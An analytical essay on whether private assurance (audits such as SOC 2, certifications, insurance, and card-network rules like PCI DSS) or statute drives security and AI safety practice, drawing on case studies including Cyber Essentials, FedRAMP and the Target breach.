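# Private assurance markets or statute: which drives AI safety practice?

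## What are private assurance and statute, and how can we tell which one drives practice?

In private assurance, private parties (buyers, auditors, certification bodies and insurers) demand and pay for checks on a firm's safety or security claims. Statute is binding law and the rules that public bodies make under it. Companies usually face both at once. A firm that sells payroll software may answer its customers' security questions, pay an accountant to examine its safeguards, and carry insurance against a break-in, while a privacy law sets out what it must do if personal data leaks.

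Writers on AI policy disagree about whether to rely on private assurance or statute. Most of the evidence comes from older fields, mainly software security, cloud services, payment cards and data protection. It is relevant to companies that sell AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running software or sending messages. It is also relevant to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

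### The private channels

The simplest private check is a list of questions that a buyer sends to a seller before signing. Colleges and universities share one such list, the *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, maintained by EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff. Vendors use it to describe their cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and legal compliance, and the current version adds questions about AI. The Cloud Security Alliance (2010) published a similar set of yes-or-no questions for cloud computing customers. Sellers report on themselves, so a questionnaire changes little unless the buyer is willing to reject a seller over a bad answer.

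An auditor's opinion gives buyers an outside check on a seller's claims. The common example is a SOC 2 report, an attestation in which an accountant gives a signed opinion on whether a firm's controls meet stated criteria. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a second login factor or a log of who used a system. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), a Type 1 report covers the accuracy of the firm's description and the design of its controls. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, with the auditor's tests and results. The firm's management chooses which services and criteria the report covers, so two SOC 2 reports can differ considerably in scope.

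Certification ends in a certificate stating that a firm or product meets a published standard. The best-known standard in this field is ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An accredited certificate involves at least three organisations. ISO writes the standard but does not certify firms itself. As ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains, separate certification bodies examine firms, and national accreditation bodies vouch for the certifiers.

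Finally, an insurer can refuse to cover a firm that lacks particular controls and, unlike a certifier, loses money when those controls fail. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that cyber insurers have converged on requiring multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance market, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

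When enough buyers, auditors or insurers ask for the same practices, these become a de facto standard that firms must follow to do business, whether or not a law requires it.

### The forms of statute

A legislature can require firms to meet a standard before they sell a product, as in civil aviation. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and divided each audit into developing the check, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aircraft certification, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. A legal requirement can therefore rely a good deal on private assurance.

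A duty to disclose is less demanding. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and their safeguards. It caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that relied more on liability, the rule that a firm must pay for harm it causes. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm and works through the fear of having to pay damages later.

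The state can also write safety terms into its own contracts. These purchasing rules belong with statute because officials make them on public authority, but they affect a firm the way a large private customer's terms would, and they bind only firms that want to sell to the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, recommends such rules as a starting point but says that even strong procurement policy is unlikely to address the risks fully.

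### What "driving practice" can mean

Different actors may write a standard, persuade or compel firms to adopt it, and check firms and penalise those that fall short. Whether harm then declines is a separate question, because firms can adopt and meet a standard that protects nobody.

In the British scheme Cyber Essentials, the state wrote the standard and private companies check compliance. CESG, the government agency that later became part of the National Cyber Security Centre, investigated attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped them. Anne W, the centre's head of industry assurance, recalls in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024) that the agency then worked with industry to build a certificate around those controls. The scheme opened in 2014, and some government contracts soon required the certificate, which helped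 it spread. Private companies issue the certificates, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted over 340 certification bodies and over 900 assessors in its *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024). There is no general legal duty to hold the certificate, and much of the evidence about harm comes from an insurer.

In fire safety, by contrast, insurers developed many of the standards behind fire-prevention and building codes, and builders, courts and lawmakers later accepted them as the state of the art, according to a Cato Institute publication summarising work by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. Someone who looked only at the finished codes would credit the legislature with rules that insurers had drafted.

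### Four tests, and how each misleads

If a practice was common before any law required it, that is some evidence that the law didn't drive it. But firms that expect a law may comply early to spread the cost, influence the drafting or argue that legislation is unnecessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that governments are unlikely to sit idle while private arrangements take shape, and companies can see this too. A voluntary practice that appears in the year before a statute may therefore be an early effect of the statute, and even a vetoed bill may lastingly change what firms do. A law that copies existing practice may also bring in the laggards and stop the leaders from backsliding.

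In principle, a stronger test is **whether practice differs between places with and without the law**, because the places without it serve as a comparison group. But a company that sells in both places often finds it cheaper to run the same controls everywhere, which removes the difference even when the law caused the practice. Places that legislate may also have already had more careful firms or worse accidents. Useful comparisons are scarce. Stein and colleagues briefly compared their American cases with European and British counterparts and found no major deviations, but they described who audits whom and did not measure how well any regime works.

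DSIT's contractor surveyed 606 organisations that held a Cyber Essentials certificate or had let one lapse. The most common main reason for first obtaining it was that government contracts mandated it, given by 35%. Respondents also reported that a third of all the contracts they had signed in the previous year required the certificate. This is direct evidence that buyers, especially the state, spread the scheme. The same organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, which is possible because a contract can lead a firm to buy the certificate without being the reason it adopts the safeguards. But DSIT suspects overconfidence, and other findings support that suspicion. A comparison group of 516 organisations that had never held the certificate rated their own understanding of security about as highly, while certified firms said in interviews that the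 process had exposed gaps they had not known about.

The most important test is **whether outcomes improved**, and it is also the hardest to run cleanly. The evaluation repeats a finding from 2022 claims data that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer insurance claims than others holding the same policy. Anne W gives a later figure of 92%, from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. But certificates were not assigned at random, and DSIT notes that the organisations that seek them may already lean towards good security. Some of the gap would have existed without the scheme. Claims data also omit uninsured losses. And the scheme can help its members a lot while having little effect on the country as a whole. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasted ministers' celebration of the scheme's tenth anniversary with record levels of cyberattack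 and just over 31,000 certificates among more than five million eligible organisations.

Private demand often rests on a law, which complicates all four tests. The Journal of Accountancy listed pressure from regulators among the reasons for the demand that led to SOC 2. It gave the example of a health care provider that sends patient data to a contractor and must rely on the contractor's privacy controls to meet its own regulatory obligations. When the provider demands an audit, it passes a legal duty down the supply chain, even though the demand looks like a market at work. Insurance depends on law even more clearly. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on AI that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause unless liability gives them something to insure against.

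Workers' compensation, the system under which American employers pay for injuries at work without proof of fault, shows why the effects of private assurance and statute are hard to separate. States in the 1910s clearly assigned the liability to employers, which gave private insurers a reason to send inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces. Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 through better technology and safer practices. To separate the two effects, we would need to estimate the injury rate without the liability rule, and then with the rule but without the inspectors. Knowing which came first, or what employers said at the time, would not be enough.

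### Moral hazard, adverse selection and externality

Three ideas from economics explain why private checks sometimes fail even when everyone involved is honest.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. A firm with full cover against hacking has less reason to spend money on preventing it. Insurers counter this by leaving part of the loss with the customer, charging careful firms less, monitoring customers and refusing to pay those who break the terms. Insurance makes the world safer only if these efforts more than make up for the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this a "net regulatory effect". The baseline is the level of care that markets, self-interest and liability would produce without insurance.

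Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest parties tend to be the most eager to buy insurance or certification. An insurer that cannot tell safe customers from risky ones charges them all the same price, which attracts the risky ones and drives the safe ones away. A lax certifier has a similar problem because it attracts firms that would fail a strict examination. Selection can also run the other way, as it may in Cyber Essentials. If careful firms are more likely to join a scheme, the scheme looks more effective than it is.

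An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not included in its price. When a software supplier's weak security lets criminals steal the records of its customers' customers, the loss may fall on neither the supplier nor the firms that bought the software. Benefits can also go to outsiders. Hidden tracking devices in cars deter thieves, so each owner who buys one also protects strangers without being paid for it. Insurers that cover many cars gain from this wider deterrence, and Ben-Shahar and Logue report that they often discount premiums by 20% for owners who fit a device. Insurance can correct externalities this way only for losses that insurers have to pay. It is less effective when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when one failure affects many insured firms at once.

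### The dispute

Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the best-known case for private assurance, argues that insurers have better information than governments and that competition rewards them for using it. An insurer can charge customers more for going without a safeguard and let each decide whether it is worth the cost, whereas a regulator must decide whether to require it of everyone. Trout adds that markets can revise their requirements as evidence about a risk comes in, which is attractive when the technology changes faster than legislatures do.

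Schwarcz and Wolff answer with the history of cyber insurance. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed how firms had set up their safeguards, and most set premiums by revenue or industry, so a firm that improved its security often saved nothing. Few laws required firms to report incidents other than breaches of personal data, and without reports insurers could not learn which controls worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the pattern, limiting their customers' liability through lawyers and "symbolic safeguards" without reducing the risk. Trout replies that cyber insurers have since begun to scan their customers' systems continuously, and that premiums based only on a firm's size still make it pay for taking on more risk.

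The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, promote insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence as ways to govern AI, but they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats a legal mandate for audits as a hedge in case market forces prove too weak, and acknowledges that a mandate could burden developers without making anyone safer. Trout wants laws that assign liability clearly and require disclosure, and calls SB 53 a step in the right direction. Schwarcz and Wolff also welcome the law, because incident reports would give insurers and regulators the data that cyber insurers lacked. They disagree about what insurers will do once the data exist. Trout expects insurers who must pay for disasters to work hard at preventing them, while Schwarcz and Wolff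 doubt that insurers will know which safeguards to demand, or will risk losing customers by checking for them.

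## How did security audits become a condition of selling cloud services?

A firm can inspect its own servers, but a cloud provider will not let each of its thousands of customers inspect the machines they share. No general American statute requires software companies to obtain a SOC 2 report. Yet *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) describes large buyers relying increasingly on these reports when they choose suppliers. This makes cloud services a strong candidate for a case in which buyers, rather than legislators, set the standard.

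### Inside a SOC 2 examination

When a large customer asks an online payroll software company for its SOC 2 report, the company first decides what the examination will cover. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the Trust Services Criteria under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update* (2011), which the audit firm Schellman wrote when the first guide came out, noted that an examination had to include at least one of the five. Security has since become mandatory, and the other four are optional. The company also chooses which products to submit, so it can include a well-maintained flagship and leave out a neglected older product.

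Next the company matches its own controls to the criteria, which mostly describe results and let the company choose how to achieve them. One criterion concerns withdrawing access from people who no longer need it. The payroll company might meet it with a rule that the IT team closes a departing employee's accounts within one working day. Another vendor might allow a week, if its accountant agrees that this is soon enough given the risk.

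Management then describes the system in writing and signs an assertion that the description is fair and the controls suitable. The accountant tests that assertion. In a Type 1 examination, the accountant considers whether the controls in place on one date would meet the criteria if people followed them. In a Type 2, the accountant tests whether people followed them over a period, usually three to twelve months, for example by checking how soon accounts were closed for a sample of employees who left. Young companies often start with a Type 1 because it needs no track record, but buyers can't learn from it whether anyone follows the controls.

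The buyer receives a long report rather than a certificate. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains the accountant's opinion, management's assertion, a description of the system, and any test results. The accountant can give a clean opinion, a qualified one if the company missed part of the criteria, or an adverse one. A report with a clean opinion can still list exceptions. For example, the accountant may have found three accounts that stayed open for a month and judged that other controls made up for them.

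So the value of the report depends on whether the buyer reads it carefully or just files it. A careful buyer checks that it covers the right product and a recent period, and goes through the exceptions. The buyer also checks which controls the vendor expects customers to run themselves, and which suppliers, often including a large cloud host, have controls that the accountant left out. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes a client whose software contractor claimed to have a SOC 2. When the client and its auditor read the file together, they found that it contained no accountant's opinion and that the contractor had put the report together itself.

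Even a genuine report does not transfer the risk, because a customer remains responsible for protecting information when a breach happens at its supplier, as the Journal of Accountancy points out. That may be one reason why buyers who accept audits still send questionnaires. Zeltser's *Cloud Security Beyond SAS 70* suggested the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, a free list from an industry programme that let a vendor prepare one set of answers for many clients. Standard documents save only part of the work. Firms certified under the British Cyber Essentials scheme gave DSIT's contractor rough estimates that checking an uncertified supplier took them 264 minutes on average and that a basic certificate saved 58 of those minutes. One large employer complained that none of its customers' questionnaires let a certified supplier skip the remaining questions.

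### The other route: ISO/IEC 27001

An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor checks whether the firm runs a working system for managing security. The firm must assess its risks, decide how to treat them, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex to the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the firm must justify in writing each one it applies or leaves out. The certification body reviews the documents, then examines the system in operation. If satisfied, it issues a certificate for three years and returns annually for a lighter check.

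The buyer gets a certificate of a page or two, with a line on scope and no test results. It is quicker to read than a SOC 2 report but reveals much less. However, the buyer can check whether the certifier is approved by an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, which can withdraw its approval. SOC 2 has no equivalent accreditation system. State boards license the accountants, and other accountants review their work.

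### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

SOC 2 grew out of a standard for financial audits, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70). According to the Journal of Accountancy, SAS 70 had guided accountants on outsourced work since 1992. If a company pays a contractor to process its payroll, the company's auditor needs to know whether the contractor's figures are reliable. Sending every customer's auditor to the contractor would be wasteful, so the contractor hired one accountant and gave the report to all the auditors. The contractor set its own control objectives, so a SAS 70 report implied no minimum level of security.

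According to Mondaq's *The Death of SAS70, the Birth of SSAE16 Standards*, hosting companies advertised a SAS 70 "certification" that the AICPA had never intended. In January 2011, Osbrach (2011), in *A new look for SAS 70 Compliance!*, called SAS 70 audits the global de facto standard for outside assurance. He worked for an accounting firm that had an interest in selling the successor. Jim Reavis, then head of the Cloud Security Alliance, told the magazine CFO that the auditors were "complicit to an extent" because their own business depended on a narrow scope. Another interviewee said that vendors often asked him for SAS 70 reports for purposes the standard did not cover.

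The AICPA responded by dividing the audit reports into three types. SOC 1 still covered controls that affect customers' financial statements, SOC 2 covered security and related areas, and SOC 3 covered the same areas as SOC 2 for general readers. ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* dates the new standard for SOC 1 to 2010, with effect for reports from 15 June 2011. The first SOC 2 guide appeared in spring 2011. *Goodbye SAS70, Hello SSAE16*, from the British Society for Computers and Law, asked whether contracts with IT suppliers should now name SOC 2 and SOC 3, which implies that buyers had already been requiring such reports in their contracts.

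Companies continued to misuse the reports after the name changed. ISACA's *Common Myths of Service Organization Controls (SOC) Reports* lists companies that called themselves SOC 1 certified and handed out the restricted reports as marketing. Vendors wanted evidence to show customers, and customers accepted the wrong report. A professional body, rather than a legislature, wrote SOC 2 as a better one.

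### How private was the demand?

The customers, however, had legal reasons to ask. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work, and auditors of the larger companies to give their own opinion. A listed company that had outsourced its payroll now had to report on controls it could not see. A SAS 70 report provided evidence about those controls, and the auditing standard that the new audit regulator issued in 2004 explained how to use one.

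The timing is consistent with the Act having raised demand for SAS 70 audits. The standard had existed for a decade before the Act, but Osbrach wrote in 2011 that it had won worldwide recognition over the previous "five to ten years". If buyers had needed no prompting, demand would probably have risen earlier. However, outsourcing also grew in those years and would have raised demand anyway. The Act cannot explain SOC 2 directly either, because most of what a cloud vendor does with customers' data has no bearing on anyone's financial accounts. The Act probably got large companies used to asking suppliers for an accountant's report, so the request was already routine when cloud vendors came along.

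The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, calls a firm that handles personal data on another's behalf a "processor". Article 28 allows companies to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. The contract must also oblige the processor to provide the information that shows compliance and to allow audits. A provider with ten thousand customers cannot host an audit team from each, so it has good reason to offer a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate instead. Both were in use years before the GDPR applied, and the regulation names neither, but it gave every European customer a reason to ask for evidence.

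Law also shapes the supply of audits. American states license accountants and generally reserve attestation reports to licensed firms, so the seller of a fake SOC 2 report intrudes on a legal monopoly as well as misleading a customer. European law requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body, so the chain of approval behind an ISO certificate leads back to a body appointed by the state. A licence does not make an accountant insist on a demanding scope, and the vendor still pays for the audit. But an accountant who signs a false opinion can lose the right to practise, a sanction that buyers could not have created by contract.

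The evidence suggests that private bodies wrote the standards and buyers spread them, while statutes increased demand for audits and backed the auditors' credentials. No one knows how widely SOC 2 would have spread without Sarbanes-Oxley and privacy law. The Journal of Accountancy attributed the demand for assurance on confidentiality and privacy to the growth of outsourcing and to worries about liability. Of these two causes, only the growth of outsourcing would exist without law.

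### The state as a customer: FedRAMP

The US government wanted stricter terms than SOC 2 offered. In December 2011 the White House budget office set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, to approve cloud services for federal use. Agencies already had a statutory duty to secure their systems, and FedRAMP let a provider prove its security once and reuse the result with many agencies. The programme leaves providers far less choice than SOC 2 does, because the government sets the controls, more than 300 of them at the middle of its three main levels. An accredited private assessor tests the controls at the provider's expense, a federal official decides whether to accept the remaining risks, and the provider must keep reporting on its vulnerabilities.

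Congress did not write the programme into law until December 2022, so for its first eleven years FedRAMP was purely a purchasing rule.

The strict requirements could make authorisation expensive and slow. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, reported in 2024 that agencies and providers gave widely varying estimates of the cost, some in the millions of dollars, and that agencies did not track costs consistently. Approval could take more than a year. A provider usually also needed an agency to sponsor it, which was hard for a small company with no federal customers to arrange. In March 2025 the programme began a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, that replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks and removes the need for a sponsor.

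The money and time spent on authorisation did not prevent the best-known failure. In May and June 2023, hackers whom the government linked to China read the email of senior officials at the State and Commerce Departments, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The mailboxes were on Microsoft's Exchange Online, which had a FedRAMP authorisation. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired, and they used it to forge proof of identity. State Department staff reported the intrusion. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented it and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The board advised FedRAMP to re-examine older authorisations and to create a process for special reviews.

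Microsoft kept its federal customers because the government could not easily replace its email system. A buyer can set standards only if it can switch suppliers, and the same limit applies to any private customer that depends on one of a few large suppliers.

### Are certified firms safer?

It is nearly impossible to tell from public records whether SOC 2 audits reduce break-ins, because vendors share their reports under confidentiality terms and nobody keeps a full list of break-ins. Studies of ISO/IEC 27001 have focused more on profits and share prices than on security incidents. DSIT found that among 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but had never held Cyber Essentials, a British scheme, 42% said they met only some of that scheme's five basic controls. Self-reports from 53 organisations are weak evidence, but the finding is consistent with how ISO/IEC 27001 works, since a firm can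 run a good process for choosing safeguards and still leave out a basic one.

Cyber Essentials has better data, because the insurer behind its free policy counts claims. British ministers like to quote the result, the 92% figure that Anne W gave. Clark, then cyber security minister, used it as proof in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, her speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary in October 2024. She said the government had always believed the scheme improved security and that "we can now prove that it does".

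The figure goes back at least to early September 2024 and the *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) from IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government. IASME's announcement gives the percentage but not the number of claims, the size of the two groups or any adjustment for organisations' size or industry. It also refers to fewer claims, whereas Clark described how likely an organisation was to make one. The two statements agree only if IASME counted claims per insured organisation.

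The estimated reduction also rose quickly. NCSC (2022), the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review, put it at 60% for small and medium-sized firms, and a year later the centre gave 80%. The scheme may have become more effective, but a few claims or a different comparison group could produce the same increase.

The main difficulty is that certified and uncertified policyholders may differ in ways that affect their claims. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* says the free policy, which pays up to £25,000, goes to British organisations with a turnover under £20 million that have certified their whole organisation and opted in. An uncertified firm with the same policy presumably bought it, and adverse selection may make such buyers riskier than average. A certified firm may forget it has the cover, or may claim on a larger policy held elsewhere, as some of the organisations that DSIT's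 contractor interviewed could have done. Any of these would lower certified firms' claims relative to uncertified firms', even if certification prevented no attacks.

Firms' answers to the same survey suggest that certification is less often a voluntary choice by careful firms than one might think. Only 16% gave better security as their main reason for first certifying, and the share was 9% among firms with fewer than ten staff. Another 17% cited a customer's requirement and 19% wanted to reassure customers, in addition to the 35% who had a contractual requirement. DSIT attributes that 35% to government contracts, but the survey option mentioned only "a contract requirement", so private buyers may account for part of it. Firms that certify under pressure are not obviously more careful than others, but they do differ in other ways, notably size. Nearly 31% of large private businesses held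 the certificate in 2023, against 0.2% of the smallest.

Evidence about the controls themselves is stronger. DSIT cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues in which the five controls dealt with 99% of the internet-borne vulnerabilities examined. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a university study, also found that they work well against attackers who use widely available tools remotely, the threat the scheme was designed to counter. These tests show how the controls perform when a firm applies them properly, but for the basic certificate the firm assesses itself and a board member signs the answers. Only the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

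St James's Place, a wealth manager, requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner businesses and told IASME that security incidents had fallen by around 80%. Because the company imposed the certificate, self-selection is less of a concern than in the claims data. However, the figure comes from one company reporting on its own network, and other safeguards may have changed over the same period.

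DSIT's evaluators did not try to count attacks, reasoning that attacks are rare for any one firm and that victims often don't disclose them. They also decided against tracking firms from before certification to a year or more after it, which would have taken too long. Instead they asked those who used the scheme to manage their suppliers' risk whether incidents had fallen. Of these, 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% found it too hard to say. Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025) records another minister telling Parliament in December 2025 that the government held no data on whether certified organisations had reported incidents. He cited the 92% figure in the same answer.

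The five controls almost certainly prevent common attacks, and a firm that adopts them because of the certificate is probably safer, but the published figures aren't enough to establish how much safer. Matching certificates to reported incidents, by firm size and industry, would help measure the difference, and the government already has the list of certificate holders.

Low takeup of Cyber Essentials is a separate problem, despite recent growth. Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, reports a record 61,430 certificates, 20% more than a year earlier. The government has been trying to spread the scheme further through private buyers. In 2024 it issued a joint statement with six of the largest banks and building societies about using the certificate in their supplier checks, and NCSC's *Secure your supply chain* now urges large organisations to require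 it. Of the firms DSIT surveyed that had held the certificate, 15% required it of their own suppliers. One user told the evaluators that "the government approach of asking nicely is not working".

### Rewriting the criteria for AI

Supporters of private assurance, such as Trout, argue that markets can revise their requirements faster than legislatures. SOC 2 gives this argument mixed support. In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of the Trust Services Criteria that would merge overlapping criteria, remove some and add others. The draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (wording an input so that an AI system misbehaves) and data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from), according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026).

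Under the current criteria, points of focus are aids to judgement, and the accountant need not assess whether the vendor has addressed each one. If the final text keeps that rule, a vendor could receive a clean opinion without addressing some of the AI items.

The timetable is also slow. The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms could adopt them earlier. A Type 2 examination needs months of evidence, so many buyers would not see a report under the new criteria before the second half of 2028. IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017) shows that the AICPA issued its previous draft revision in September 2016, for adoption in 2017. Between the two drafts, it updated the points of focus once, in 2022, without changing the criteria themselves.

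California signed SB 53, its disclosure law for large AI developers, a year before the accountants' draft appeared. The comparison is rough because the law covers far fewer companies and has different requirements, but it doesn't support the idea that private standards always move first. Private buyers and sellers have responded faster through questionnaires, to which a buyer can add a question about AI in an afternoon, and through new products. Also in October 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the AICPA had joined an insurance start-up to offer a separate review of AI systems and agents. Meanwhile, a company that sells AI agents can hold a clean SOC 2 report whose tests cover its logins, backups and software changes in detail, but not how the agents behave.

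## Did the card industry's own security rules work without a law?

The card companies wrote the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data. A shop that takes payment cards therefore has much less choice over its controls than a cloud vendor, which largely chooses the controls its SOC 2 report will cover. No federal statute in the United States requires PCI DSS, so it is probably the strongest case of private rule-making in computer security.

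Visa, Mastercard and three smaller networks merged their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard in 2004, and a council they founded now maintains it. Verizon (2024), whose consultants assess firms against the standard, counts 11 updates in 21 years. Version 4.0 took effect in 2024, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to meet all of it. It has 12 main requirements, such as testing systems regularly and limiting who can see card data, which the previous version split into 252 detailed ones.

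### How the contracts work

When a customer pays by card, one bank has issued the card and another collects the money for the merchant. A network such as Visa connects the two banks and sets the rules. The network has contracts with the banks but usually not with the merchant. Its rules make the merchant's bank responsible for the merchant's compliance, and the bank requires that compliance in its own contract with the merchant.

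Larger merchants must pass regular outside assessments, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. The outside assessors are private companies approved by the council, but the merchant chooses and pays its assessor, which creates a conflict of interest.

Penalties follow the same contracts. The network fines the bank, and the bank recovers the money from the merchant. After a breach, the merchant may also have to reimburse the banks that issued the stolen cards for fraudulent purchases and the cost of replacing the cards. The merchant's own bank can also stop processing its card payments. Banks share a list of merchants they have dropped, so a merchant on it struggles to find another bank.

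### How many firms comply?

Firms find it hard to stay compliant. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) uses interim assessments, which firms undergo some months before the formal annual assessment, and nearly all the firms had passed a formal one before. The share that met every requirement at the interim check rose from 48.4% in 2015 to a peak of 55.4% in 2016, fell to 27.9% in 2019, recovered to 43.4% in 2020, and then dropped every year to 14.3% in 2023, the latest figure.

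The fall in full compliance was probably less serious than it looks. A firm that misses one control out of hundreds counts as a failure, and although fewer firms complied fully, firms on average lacked only 4.5% of the required controls in 2023, against 7.7% in 2019. The sample is also small. Verizon's percentages and totals fit about 65 assessments in 2023 and 35 in 2022, which would mean that roughly nine firms complied fully in 2023 and eleven in 2022. Verizon blames part of the decline on the work of moving to version 4.0, and warns that its data, from six assessment companies, are bound to contain some bias.

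But some of the missing controls were basic. Firms fell short on required vulnerability scans in 38.5% of the 2023 assessments and on installing security patches in 24.6%. Verizon describes a "fire and forget" approach, in which firms put a control in place and never test whether it still works. An earlier edition, which the trade magazine Digital Transactions covered in 2015, found that only 28.6% of firms were still fully compliant a year after passing.

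### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for about 250,000 American merchants, passed its security assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that criminals had broken into its systems. Visa then took Heartland off its list of compliant companies, put it on probation and fined the banks that sponsored it, according to the announcement quoted in *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009). Heartland passed a new assessment on 30 April, and Visa restored it to the list in early May. Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010) announced that Heartland would pay up to $60 million to the banks that had issued the affected Visa cards.

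Sources disagreed about whether the standard had failed or Heartland had stopped following it. Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009), a law firm's note, said Heartland had fallen out of compliance some time after April 2008. Electronic Payments International, a trade magazine, blamed the standard. It pointed out that Heartland held a valid assessment when the breach happened, and suggested that Visa delisted the company to protect itself from lawsuits. There is also a technical reason to blame the standard. The intruders' software captured card data as it crossed Heartland's internal network, and PCI DSS required encryption only on open, public networks.

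Target, one of the largest American retailers, passed its card-security assessment in September 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) uses press reports and expert analyses to reconstruct the breach that followed. Attackers stole a login from a small refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing. By 30 November they had infected most of Target's tills with software that copied card data from the machines' memory, where it was unencrypted. Target's security software raised repeated alarms, but staff did not act on them. The company learned of the theft from the Department of Justice on 12 December. The thieves took details of 40 million card accounts, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* put Target's reported costs at $248 million.

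The evidence of a lapse is stronger at Target. The standard required a second proof of identity for remote access to payment networks, and Target rarely asked small contractors for one. The committee's staff noted that the billing system was not technically part of the payment system. But the attackers apparently moved from the billing system to the payment system, which suggests Target had not separated them properly. If so, the billing system should also have been subject to the standard, and the assessor either missed the connection or accepted Target's account of it.

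Defenders of the standard also cite Verizon's investigations of breached firms. According to Information Security Buzz's summary of the 2017 findings, no breached firm had been fully compliant when it was breached. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because about half of all firms were missing at least one control in those years, and investigators who know that a breach occurred search harder than routine assessors do. The breached firms also did worse on 10 of the 12 main requirements, which is stronger evidence and suggests that the controls do protect firms that keep them running. But a bank could not tell from an annual pass which firms did so.

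### Who pays for a counterfeit card?

In 2015 the networks tried a different approach to fraud. Thieves could copy the magnetic stripe on an American card onto a blank one. A chip makes this much harder because it generates a new code for every transaction. Card issuers had usually paid for counterfeit fraud, so merchants had little reason to buy terminals that could read chips.

The card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that they would change who paid for fraud losses. From 1 October 2015, if a bank had issued a chip card and the merchant had no terminal to read it, the merchant would bear the loss. If both or neither had adopted chips, the bank would still pay. Banks collected from merchants through chargebacks, which require a merchant to return the money from a disputed sale (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*).

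Merchants responded by accepting chip cards. Visa (2019) counted 3.7 million American locations that took them in June 2019, up from 392,000 in September 2015. According to the Kansas City Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, chips went from under 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards. Other countries had often switched earlier, many of them after their governments urged or required it.

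The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud in March 2019 was 87% lower than in September 2015 at merchants that had upgraded to chip terminals, and 62% lower across all American merchants. The second figure is the fairer test, since counterfeiters could move to shops that hadn't upgraded. The Kansas City Fed's figures cover debit cards from larger banks over a longer period. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 spent in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then climbed back to 9.1 cents in 2021.

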